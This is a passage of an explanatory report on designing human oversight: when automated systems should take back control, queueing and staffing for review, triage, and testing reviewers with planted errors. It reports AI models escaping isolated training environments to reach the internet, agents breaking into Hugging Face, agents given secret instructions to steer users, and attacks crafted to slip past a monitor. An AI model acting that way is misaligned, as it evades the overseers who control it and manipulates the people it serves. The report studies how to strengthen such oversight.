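Qp(t) is the expected value of the person's decision, and P(t) gives the likelihood of an answer at each moment. At the deadline d, the wait cost reaches its maximum and stops growing, for instance because the meeting is over. If the machine asks but takes control back at time T, the value is:

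U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Qp(t) − C(t)]dt + S(T)[Qm(T) − C(T)]

S(T) is the chance that nobody has answered by T. The integral covers cases where the person answers in time, and the rest of the equation covers cases where the machine has to decide.

Suppose the person's decision is worth 60 points more than the machine's, and the chance of an answer is 10% a minute, so people take 10 minutes on average. The wait costs 1 point a minute at first, and this rate doubles every five minutes. Waiting another minute brings a 10% chance of gaining 60 points, which is worth 6 points. The machine should wait until another minute costs that much:

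2^(T/5) = 6, so T = 5 × log₂ 6 ≈ 13 minutes

The table compares different time limits with letting the machine decide at once. It treats the 10% as a continuous rate.

| Machine takes control after | Person has answered | Gain from better decisions | Average wait cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 13 minutes | 73% | 44 | 17 | 27 |
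| 20 minutes | 86% | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | 60 | 237 | −177 |

A 60-minute limit gets an answer almost every time, but its results are much worse than never asking. A manager who judged the system by its share of answered requests would still choose it. The limit doesn't have to be exact, since anything from 10 to 16 minutes comes within about a point of the best result.

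The limit should be shorter for people who answer slowly, because each minute spent waiting for them is worth less. If the chance of an answer falls to 5% a minute, the machine should wait about 8 minutes before taking back control. If the chance rises to 20%, it should wait about 18. If the person's decision is worth less than 10 points more than the machine's, the machine shouldn't request a decision at all, because even the first minute of waiting does more harm than good.

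This calculation assumes that the machine's decision doesn't improve while it waits. Friday's decisions sometimes did improve, because a location sensor could show whether the user was on the way to the meeting. In that case, waiting longer is better.

### Why steady costs give no stopping point

Suppose waiting loses a steady 2 points a minute instead of an accelerating amount. The 10% chance of an answer in the next minute is still worth 6 points, so the machine should wait at minute 1. It should also wait at minute 500, because the next minute brings the same loss and the same chance of an answer, and taking control can't recover the points already lost. If the loss were a steady 7 points a minute, the machine should have decided at once. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that when losses from waiting don't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, a machine that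 was right to ask should keep waiting.

Few designers should follow this advice literally, because the longer a person stays silent, the less likely they usually are to answer. Suppose the person has a 20% chance of having left for the day, in which case they will never reply, and otherwise they answer at the usual 10% a minute. After 21 minutes without a reply, the chance that they are still there has fallen from 80% to about a third. Waiting another minute then gains only about 2 points, which equals the harm from the delay, so the machine should take control. A time limit can therefore make sense even when every minute of delay does the same harm, and the system can set a better limit if it knows whether the person is at work.

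### Paying for more time

Friday could gain time by postponing a meeting, which annoyed the other attendees but kept them from waiting in a room. In the model, a postponement carries a fixed penalty and returns the wait cost to an earlier level.

In the example, suppose nobody has answered after 10 minutes, when each minute of waiting already loses 4 points. The machine can give up points to set the clock back 10 minutes, so that waiting loses 1 point a minute again. The table shows the most points this reset is worth, assuming the machine takes control at the best moment with or without it.

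| Average time to answer | Value of the postponement |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | About 0 points |
| 20 minutes | 8 points |
| 10 minutes | 24 points |
| 5 minutes | 25 points |
| 2 minutes | 8 points |

Postponement helps most when an answer is neither very likely nor very unlikely. People who take 50 minutes probably won't answer even with the extra time. People who take 2 minutes will probably answer soon anyway, so the machine gives up points for 10 minutes in which waiting loses fewer points, then uses only a few of those minutes. If the machine gives up 15 points to postpone, doing so is worthwhile only for the people in the table who take 5 or 10 minutes.

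Postponing again is often less useful. Colleagues may forgive one delayed meeting but resent the third, so each postponement does more harm than the last. The first postponement also slows the growth of the harm from waiting, which leaves less for another to prevent. If every minute of waiting does the same harm, postponing prevents none of it.

Scerri and colleagues rebuilt Friday so that it planned its requests and postponements in advance, and changed the plan when the user moved away from their desk. They report that it made thousands of sensible decisions over several months, though they were judging their own system. Some users still wanted more control, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require Friday to ask first. This is a useful precaution because nobody knows exactly how many points to deduct for cancelling a meeting with the director, and a user who forbids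 Friday to cancel one doesn't need to know.

### Ten seconds, then a controlled stop

UN Regulation 157, an international rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways, requires the car to prompt the driver to take over when it can't continue driving itself. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the prompt before starting this manoeuvre, but it may start immediately if there is a severe fault.

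Ten seconds is well above the 2.7 seconds drivers took on average in the takeover studies. A driver who still hasn't reacted may well be asleep or ill, and waiting another 10 seconds would probably achieve little. Meanwhile, the car is getting closer to something it can't handle. In the model, a short wait followed by action is the better choice under these conditions.

The default also takes time. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then slows at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. The car therefore has to ask the driver to take over at least 524 metres before the end of the stretch it can handle. At 60 km/h, about 202 metres is enough. The regulation requires this early request for events the car knows about in advance, such as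 the motorway exit where it has to hand over. When a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

Any safe state that takes time to reach needs a similar head start, as closing the tank's valve does.

Stopping is safer than driving on when a car can't cope, but it still carries risks. On a fast road at night, the next driver may not see the stopped car in time, so pulling onto the hard shoulder is much better if the car can reach it. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down, and other systems could also let people step in after the deadline. If a bank cancels a payment because nobody approved it within an hour, a clerk who returns after 70 minutes should be able to restore it with one click instead of starting again.

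### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a default for training and testing its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors what the models do. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert has the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

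After half an hour of investigation, the responders may have found neither proof of an escape nor an innocent explanation. Under OpenAI's rule, they should then pause the model. If they had to confirm the danger first, the model would keep running.

The two 30-minute periods add up to as much as an hour, plus the time it takes to stop the run. That would have been fast enough in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, where the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach, but it would be too slow to stop a model that needs only a minute to send stolen data to an outsider.

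OpenAI could instead pause at every alert and investigate afterwards. Whether that is better depends on how many alerts are false. Suppose nine in ten alerts are false, each needless pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and lost work, and staff can clear 80% of the false alerts within 30 minutes. Pausing at once wastes $45,000 per alert on average, while checking first wastes $9,000. Since one alert in ten is real, checking first is better only if letting a real escape continue for another half hour does less than $360,000 of harm on average. A model that can break into other companies' computers could well do more. A company could also cut off the model's network access at once and let work that doesn't need it continue while staff investigate.

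On 20 September 2026, about a month after OpenAI published the rule, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The clock times below for the access, the alert and the stop come from *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The time of the response, three minutes after the alert, comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

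| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model reaches the internet |
| 10:02 | The monitoring software issues a highest-priority alert |
| About 10:05 | A responder acknowledges the alert |
| 10:32 | Thirty minutes have passed since the alert |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

The alert and the response were fast. OpenAI's own October account, relayed in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, also reports that software flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person reviewed it three minutes later. According to Business Today, the run continued while the team investigated. None of these reports mentions a pause before 12:34. If there was none, the run continued for about two hours after the August rule called for a pause, unless the responders had wrongly concluded by 10:32 that the alert was false.

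Press accounts suggest a different explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that an automatic stop failed. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), a Hungarian news article, adds that it was unclear whether someone had to stop the run by hand. If the automatic stop did fail, the system continued by default even though OpenAI's written default was to pause.

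One remedy is to make the system need permission to keep running. Many trains have a dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. A training run could work in a similar way after an alert. The computers would receive permission to run for 30 minutes, and only a responder who had cleared the alert could renew it. If nobody answered, or if the software that sends stop orders failed, the permission would expire and the run would stop. However, a fault in the renewal system would also stop runs that were working properly. The computers would have to enforce the time limit in a part of the system that the model can't change.

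## Staff the queue for ordinary load and surges

A review window that is long enough for a single case can be too short when cases queue. Suppose a bank gives its staff 5 minutes to answer each request, and they need 3 minutes to judge it. If someone opens the request at once, the margin is 2 minutes. If everyone is busy for the first 4 minutes, the reviewer has only 1 minute left. The margin therefore has to cover the wait for a reviewer, which depends on how many other cases there are.

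### How long a case waits

Engineers often estimate this wait with the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. The chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy is:

P(all busy) = X / (X + Y)

X = (A^c / c!) × c / (c − A)

Y = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(c−1)/(c − 1)!

Here c is the number of reviewers. A is the workload, which is the number of cases arriving per minute multiplied by m, the average number of minutes each one takes. Y adds up the relative likelihoods of the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and X does the same for those in which everyone is busy. The chance that a case waits longer than t minutes is then:

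P(wait > t) = P(all busy) × e^(−(c − A)t/m)

With 100 cases an hour and 3 minutes each, A = 100 × 3 ÷ 60 = 5. The bank can allow a wait of 2 minutes.

| Reviewers | Share of time they are busy | Cases that wait at all | Cases that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 30% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 9% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 2% |

Five reviewers are too few, even though 100 cases an hour is exactly five people's work. The time they spend idle in a quiet spell is lost, so they never catch up after a busy one. Eight reviewers are idle more than a third of the time, but cutting two of them to save a quarter of the wages raises the share of late cases from 2% to 30%.

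At 130 cases an hour, six reviewers can finish only 120, so they fall behind by 10 cases every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 cases are waiting, and a new case waits about 40 minutes. The formula no longer applies, because it requires A to be smaller than c. Eight reviewers could keep up, but 18% of cases would wait over 2 minutes.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and wait as long as necessary. It also assumes that reviewers are equally fast and take cases in order. Review times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. These are reasonable approximations for an ordinary afternoon at the bank, but during an incident one fault can produce many cases at once.

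Suppose six reviewers receive 60 cases an hour. If the cases arrive independently, only about 1% wait more than 2 minutes. If all 60 arrive together and each takes exactly 3 minutes, the reviewers start six immediately and six more every 3 minutes, so 90% wait more than 2 minutes and the last six wait 27 minutes. The hourly average is the same in both situations, so a manager who plans from it can't see the difference.

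Reviewers may also slow down when the problem is unfamiliar. If the 100 cases an hour take 4 minutes each instead of 3, six reviewers can finish only 90, so the backlog grows by 10 cases an hour even though cases are arriving no faster.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

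The timeline combines Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission and the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | Some traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise well above the usual number and answers slow down |
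| 17:14 | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then blocks |
| 17:28 | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about that car |
| 17:55 | They call again; at about this time Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In all, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't measure the backlog. (A page by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a car.)

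Each car stayed where it was while it waited for an answer. This default does little harm when one car is waiting at a quiet junction, but when many cars were waiting, they blocked roads, and they blocked them for longer as the queue of requests grew.

The hotline for police, firefighters and other emergency workers also had a queue. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also attributed the hotline's slow answers to the surge in requests. The dispatchers had little time for these calls because they were receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. A backup can fail when the company needs it if it depends on the same people, or on others whom the same incident keeps busy.

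Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars quoted by Fortune (2025), called the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That fits Waymo's explanation that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Because each car requests confirmation in unclear situations, a larger fleet produces more requests, so the company has to review that rule or its staffing whenever it adds cars.

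Outsiders can't calculate whether Waymo had enough staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, about 43 cars each. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, 50 of the 70 would be busy on average. If each needed two minutes, Waymo would need 100. But all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often their staff help.

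That report focuses more on network delay, which for Waymo averages 150 milliseconds with assistants in the United States and 250 with those overseas. The difference of a tenth of a second could matter when the scene in front of a car is changing quickly, but it mattered much less on 20 December, when cars stood still for minutes because no assistant was free.

### Flags at AI companies

AI companies have a similar queue for reviewing their own agents' activity. At Anthropic, software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read only about 50 of them. Since the software flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, estimate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. People therefore read about one in every one to two million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

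Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for this queue. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to review them. But 50 is the number people actually review after software has filtered the flags, and nobody has published how many they could review. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could also work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough. Even at ten times the usual rate, the work would take ten weeks.

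At its usual rate of one in 2,000, the filter would pass only two or three of the 5,000 flags to a person. The backlog in the example appears if most of the flags are serious enough to need a human decision, which is plausible when many agents misbehave at once. Even then, staff may not need to read every transcript before acting. If the first 20 show agents breaking into the same server, someone can stop all the flagged agents and read the remaining transcripts later.

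Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the time from an agent's action to its remedy, as the sum of three lags:

- from the action to the software's flag
- from the flag to a person's review
- from the review to the remedy

Reporting each lag separately would show where the delays occur. More reviewers shorten only the wait between flag and review. Better detection software would shorten the delay before the flag, and a working stop button would shorten the delay after review begins. In OpenAI's September 2026 incident, nearly all the delay came after a person had started the review.

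Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden rise in the total as an alarm. That alarm would come late if a company averaged only the flags it had dealt with, because a backlog of 5,000 unread flags wouldn't show up until staff reached them, so the company should also report how many flags are open and how old the oldest is. A company could shorten its average by letting AI agents close flags, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report flags closed by agents separately.

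### When the workload sets the review time

Reviewers sometimes keep a queue from growing by spending less time on each case. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, described rejecting 50 claims at a time in 10 seconds.

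At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours, less than a month's work for one doctor. At 5 minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 doctors full-time for the two months. An insurer that employs too few doctors to read the files, and gives them a button that rejects claims in batches, has in practice decided how long a review lasts, even if it never set a deadline. We can't tell from these figures how many of the rejections were wrong, but the doctors can't have checked the files, which they are expected to do under many states' rules.

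Programmers who supervise AI agents also approve requests readily. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though some may do so simply because they prefer another design.

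Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the share falling from about 17% when it appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files the agent might delete.

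Some users bypass the queue. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. A company that asks its staff too many questions may get fewer reviews than one that asks only a few important ones.

### Deciding which case comes first

Reviewing cases in order of arrival is simple but can waste the little time available. Suppose one reviewer needs 3 minutes per case, and three cases arrive almost together, in the order shown.

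| Case | Harm if nobody reviews it | Review must start within |
|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 1 minute |
| B | £10,000 | 2 minutes |
| C | £12,000 | 10 minutes |

A reviewer who takes the cases in order of arrival handles A, is then too late for B, and handles C, preventing £12,100 of harm in total. Ranking by time left gives the same result. Ranking by harm alone puts C first, which leaves no time for the others and prevents £12,000. The best choice is B and then C, which prevents £22,000. A reviewer can find this order by sorting the cases by deadline and, whenever they can't all start in time, dropping the one that would do the least harm.

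The rule depends on an estimate of the harm before anyone has reviewed the case. Sorting 100 cases an hour at 30 seconds each takes up 50 minutes of a reviewer's time every hour. Software can sort faster, but a case it wrongly ranks as harmless may never reach a person. An attacker can also try to make a dangerous request look trivial. Dropped cases still need a safe default, and a reviewer should check a few of them to find out what the ranking misses.

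Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a kind of triage system, but triage needs information that the cars may not have. On the evening of the power cut, a car that was blocking an ambulance should have gone to the front of the queue, but the people who knew about it had to report it through the hotline. A separate emergency line would help if someone is always free to answer it.

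The order in which assistants answer requests matters even more when one case blocks others. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. The third car in a line can't follow an instruction to go until the first has moved. If a company's software treats each car as a separate case, the assistants may answer several requests before reaching the one that clears the road.

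### One answer for many cases

When many cases have the same cause, a single decision can settle all of them. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut and send instructions to its cars there. According to a manager quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the cars then no longer need to send requests about dark traffic lights during a regional power cut. If 200 cars each need 30 seconds of an assistant's time, answering them separately takes 100 minutes of work, while one decision for the whole area might take 10 minutes.

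However, a mistake now affects every case in the group. Police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions in San Francisco. If 4 of the 200 cars face an officer signalling them to stop, a general instruction to go is wrong for those 4. The company has to let such cars opt out and ask a person. It could also give the instruction to a few cars first, if the others can safely wait.

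Staff also need to recognise when requests share a cause. An assistant who sees one request at a time may answer 30 before suspecting a power cut. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It should rarely give false alarms, because few other events make dozens of cars send the same request within minutes.

### Reserve staff

Extra reviewers help most with ordinary variation and with clearing a backlog. Suppose an incident leaves 200 cases waiting while new ones arrive at 100 an hour. Six reviewers can finish 120 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by 20 an hour and takes 10 hours to clear. With ten reviewers, it shrinks by 100 an hour and clears in 2 hours. An incident that lasts a few minutes can therefore leave a team that barely handles its normal work behind for the rest of the day.

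Reserve staff can't help much in the first few minutes of a surge. If 60 cases arrive at once and each takes 3 minutes to review, a company would need 60 reviewers to start them all within 2 minutes. The usual team of six would start 54 of them late. Colleagues on call may need 15 minutes to log in and understand the problem, so they are useful only for cases that can wait that long. They also need regular practice, which takes them away from their other work. Staff in another city might cover an incident, but only if they know the local rules and the two cities don't have power cuts on the same day.

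More staff can also improve the quality of reviews. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who supervise agents to protect their attention, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment somewhat supports this. Nobody has shown how long a break restores attention, so a company would have to measure it. Each shift change also takes time, because the new reviewer has to learn what the agent is doing.

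### Filtering by machine

A machine can review every case and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused only six commands that the software would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the software alone.

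This is the company's study of a product it sells, and the dangerous commands were obvious. People might also pay more attention if they saw only a few requests a day. Even so, the gap is so large that asking tired users to approve everything is hard to defend as the safer choice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The main drawback of a filter is that nobody sees what it misses. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's software with attacks designed to get past it, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after the company made improvements. Attackers can keep looking for attacks that still get through.

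Filters also remove the easy cases, so the ones left for people take longer on average. A manager who uses the old review time may plan for too few reviewers. Suppose a filter clears 60 of the bank's 100 cases an hour. If the other 40 still took 3 minutes each, four reviewers would be enough, with about 5% of cases waiting over 2 minutes. But if they take 5 minutes on average, half of them wait over 2 minutes. The bank also has to give them a longer window, since an average review now uses up all 5 minutes.

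### Slowing the source

The remaining option is to send reviewers fewer cases. A company can pause some of its agents, keep cars out of an area, or stop accepting new orders. This works even when nobody understands the incident yet, but it reduces output, and customers may need the service most then. Waymo's suspension left people without rides during a power cut.

Slowing down also takes time to work. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, but the city received most of its reports after that, because the cars already on the road still had to get through the dark junctions or find somewhere to park. A company should therefore decide in advance when to slow down, and give someone on duty the authority to do it without a meeting.

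The number of cases waiting is a better trigger than the average wait, because staff can measure the average wait only after cases have waited. With six busy reviewers and 3 minutes per case, someone finishes every 30 seconds on average. A case that arrives when three others are waiting will wait 2 minutes on average, the longest the bank can allow. At that point the bank's software could hold back new non-urgent requests. The queue will sometimes reach three by chance in ordinary traffic, so the first response should be mild and easy to reverse. If the queue reaches 20, the bank could stop everything except emergencies.

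A company can also permanently reduce the number of requests by limiting what an agent can damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it needs less supervision. But someone has to maintain the sandbox, configuring it for each new thing the agent should be able to do.

San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow. SFMTA asks that companies consult the city's emergency services about these plans, rehearse the plans with them, and update the plans when adding cars or entering new areas. This would take companies some time and reduce their flexibility, but a plan that worked for 100 cars may fail for 1,000, and other people besides the company have to wait when it does.

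## Test whether the review works

A company can test whether reviewers catch errors in time by planting known errors in their normal work and counting how many they stop before the errors become irreversible. Other reviewers then judge the same actions without a time limit. If the second group catches more, the difference is the number of errors the first group missed because of time pressure and workload.

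*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends this method for people who supervise AI agents. The planted cases can be invented failures or replays of near misses. The tester knows the right answer to an invented case in advance, but for a replay someone first has to establish it, with enough time and resources to judge well. The framework lets each company decide how many errors to plant.

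### A test with 200 forged invoices

Suppose a company's software pays each invoice 30 minutes after preparing the payment, unless a clerk stops it. Over two months, the company plants 200 forged invoices among 20,000 real ones. If no clerk stops the payment for a forged invoice, the software blocks it when the 30 minutes end, so no money leaves the company. A rejection after that counts as a miss.

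The clerks stop 96 (48%) of the forgeries in time. Colleagues who have never seen the invoices then judge them without a time limit and catch 150 (75%).

| | Caught without a limit | Missed without a limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in live work | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Missed in live work | 62 | 42 | 104 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The difference is 27 percentage points. Since both groups judged the same invoices, the difference comes entirely from the 62 that only the second group caught and the 8 that only the first group caught. With b = 62, c = 8 and n = 200, the 95% confidence interval is:

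(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 0.27 ± 0.07

The loss due to time and workload is therefore probably between 20 and 34 points. The interval for the live catch rate is 41% to 55%. If the company decided beforehand that it needed to catch 60%, the review has failed, but more time or more clerks could probably fix it. If it needed to catch 90%, even unlimited time wouldn't be enough, and the clerks would need better information.

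The calculation treats the 200 results as independent. If five clerks did all the live work and one of them missed nearly everything, the interval should be wider than calculated, and the problem may be training rather than a short review window.

The misses also need sorting. Suppose the clerks approved 64 of the 104 forgeries, never opened 26, and rejected 14 too late. More staff or a longer hold would help with the last 40. The 64 approvals might be due to haste, but some of those forgeries may have been too good for anyone to spot. (Even if the software cancelled unanswered payments, the company shouldn't credit the clerks with catching the 26.)

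The group without a time limit also has the advantage that one in five of its requests is a forgery, compared with one in a hundred in live work, and people who keep finding forgeries look harder. The company gives this group all 200 forgeries but only 800 real requests, because judging all 20,200 requests at 15 minutes each would take about 5,000 hours instead of 250. To separate this effect from that of the time limit, the company can have a third group judge the same 1,000 requests at the normal pace. If the third group catches 120 forgeries, or 60%, about 15 of the 27 points are due to the time limit. The other 12 are due to the live workload and the rarity of forgeries, and a longer window might not recover them.

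### Where to plant the errors

When software filters the cases first, the company should plant errors before the filter. Suppose it plants 100 errors, the filter passes 90 to reviewers, and the reviewers catch 60. A company that planted errors only in the reviewers' queue would report a catch rate of 67%, but the whole process caught only 60%. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of errors that both the software and the reviewers miss. A planted error should count as caught only once someone has stopped the action, so the test has to cover all three lags from action to remedy.

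According to Pistillo and colleagues, outside testers have planted failures to test the monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what that software flags. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers covered people approving a coding agent's commands. A test of the review staff would be slow. If Anthropic's staff read 50 transcripts a week and five were planted, they would need 40 weeks to review 200 planted transcripts. The company would also have to give them more reading time, or the planted transcripts would displace real cases.

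Large decisions are even harder to test this way. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals for decisions such as whether to release a model, and counting how many the managers override. They cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen it anyway. A company that makes a dozen large decisions a year can't plant enough flaws to calculate a useful override rate, so its managers would have to practise on old proposals with flaws added.

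Some of the planted errors should benefit the company. The EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. An insurer's staff may likewise be better at catching invalid claims that the software has approved than valid claims it has wrongly refused, so the insurer should plant both.

Planting an error in live work is too dangerous in some jobs. A false missile on a working air-defence screen could lead a crew to fire at a real aircraft, so crews need to be tested on simulators or recorded data.

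### Airport screeners and laboratories

Airports have used planted errors for years. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and records how often screeners spot them. The EDPS says that the images appear at unpredictable intervals and that screeners get immediate feedback, so the test also gives them practice.

A projected image tests only the person at the screen. Inspectors also try to carry mock weapons through checkpoints, which tests the searches of bags and passengers as well. Either kind of test is useful only if someone acts on the results. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2016 report in which US government auditors urged the agency to make sure its test data were complete and to use them fully in training.

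American clinical laboratories have to analyse test samples without knowing the correct results, and they face sanctions if they fail. They can often tell which samples these are, so federal rules require the regular staff to analyse them alongside patients' samples, using the usual methods. Otherwise, a laboratory could give the test samples to its best technician and repeat each analysis five times.

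### When reviewers know about the test

People who suspect a test tend to be more careful, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted errors to overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. To limit this, a company can tell reviewers that tests happen all year without saying when. Keeping the whole programme secret is a poor solution, because staff will eventually find out and may stop trusting their managers.

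Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. If every planted invoice comes from the same template, the catch rate will rise while real forgeries still get through. The company can check for this by comparing the catch rates for planted and real fraud. Suppose the clerks stopped 60 real frauds in the same two months, and suppliers later reported another 90 that the clerks had missed. The clerks then caught at most 40% of the real frauds, since some may never be discovered. That is below the 48% for planted invoices, which suggests that the planted ones were easier to spot.

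A reviewer who finds a real fraud may also assume it is a test and not report it. Staff should therefore treat every case as real, and the tester should wait until staff have acted before revealing that a case was planted.

Fear distorts the results in other ways. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. It gives the example of Polish employment offices, where staff rarely overruled an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. A handbook told staff that the system recorded every correction, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check their corrections and make them explain themselves.

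If a company punishes clerks for missing planted errors, they may start rejecting every invoice that looks slightly odd, so the company also needs to count the valid payments they reject. Before blaming anyone for a miss, it should check whether the person had enough time and information to catch the error.

### What routine records show

Planting errors is expensive, but most review software already records how long cases stay open and what reviewers decide. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking several measures from these records alongside the catch rate.

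| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | A case left open on the screen during lunch |
| Share expiring unanswered | Cases that nobody judged | Staff who approve everything just before the deadline |
| Age of the oldest open case | A growing backlog | Staff who keep up by skimming |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree with the system | Whether their disagreements were correct |

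These records give stronger evidence that a review failed than that it worked. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna is strong evidence that doctors didn't read the files. But an average of 5 minutes wouldn't show that they had, because the software can't detect whether someone is thinking about a case or answering an email.

The override rate is particularly easy to misread. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to an external audit cited by the EDPS, officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. They may have corrected every mistake if the system was wrong in 5% of cases, but if it was wrong in 20%, they corrected at most a quarter of its mistakes, and fewer if some of their changes were wrong. To estimate how often the system was wrong, someone has to judge a sample of the cases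 independently. The Dutch regulator therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation.

It also suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select. A fraud team that sees only flagged people may come to assume that they are all suspicious. Including random cases makes that assumption less safe and shows how often reviewers find "fraud" in people the software considered ordinary.

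Targets can make the records misleading. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax and benefit data and sent debt notices, many of them wrong. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. A manager who looked only at output would have thought the team was doing well.

For work that passes through several AI agents, Reid and colleagues propose asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished task, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The tester records how accurate the account is, how long it took, and which exchanges between agents the reviewer missed. This tests understanding better than time on screen does, but a reviewer who can reconstruct the task afterwards may still have been too slow to stop the action.

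### What the law says about time

No general European or British rule on human oversight sets a minimum time for a review. However, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A company whose reviewers have too little time to intervene would struggle to show that its oversight is effective.

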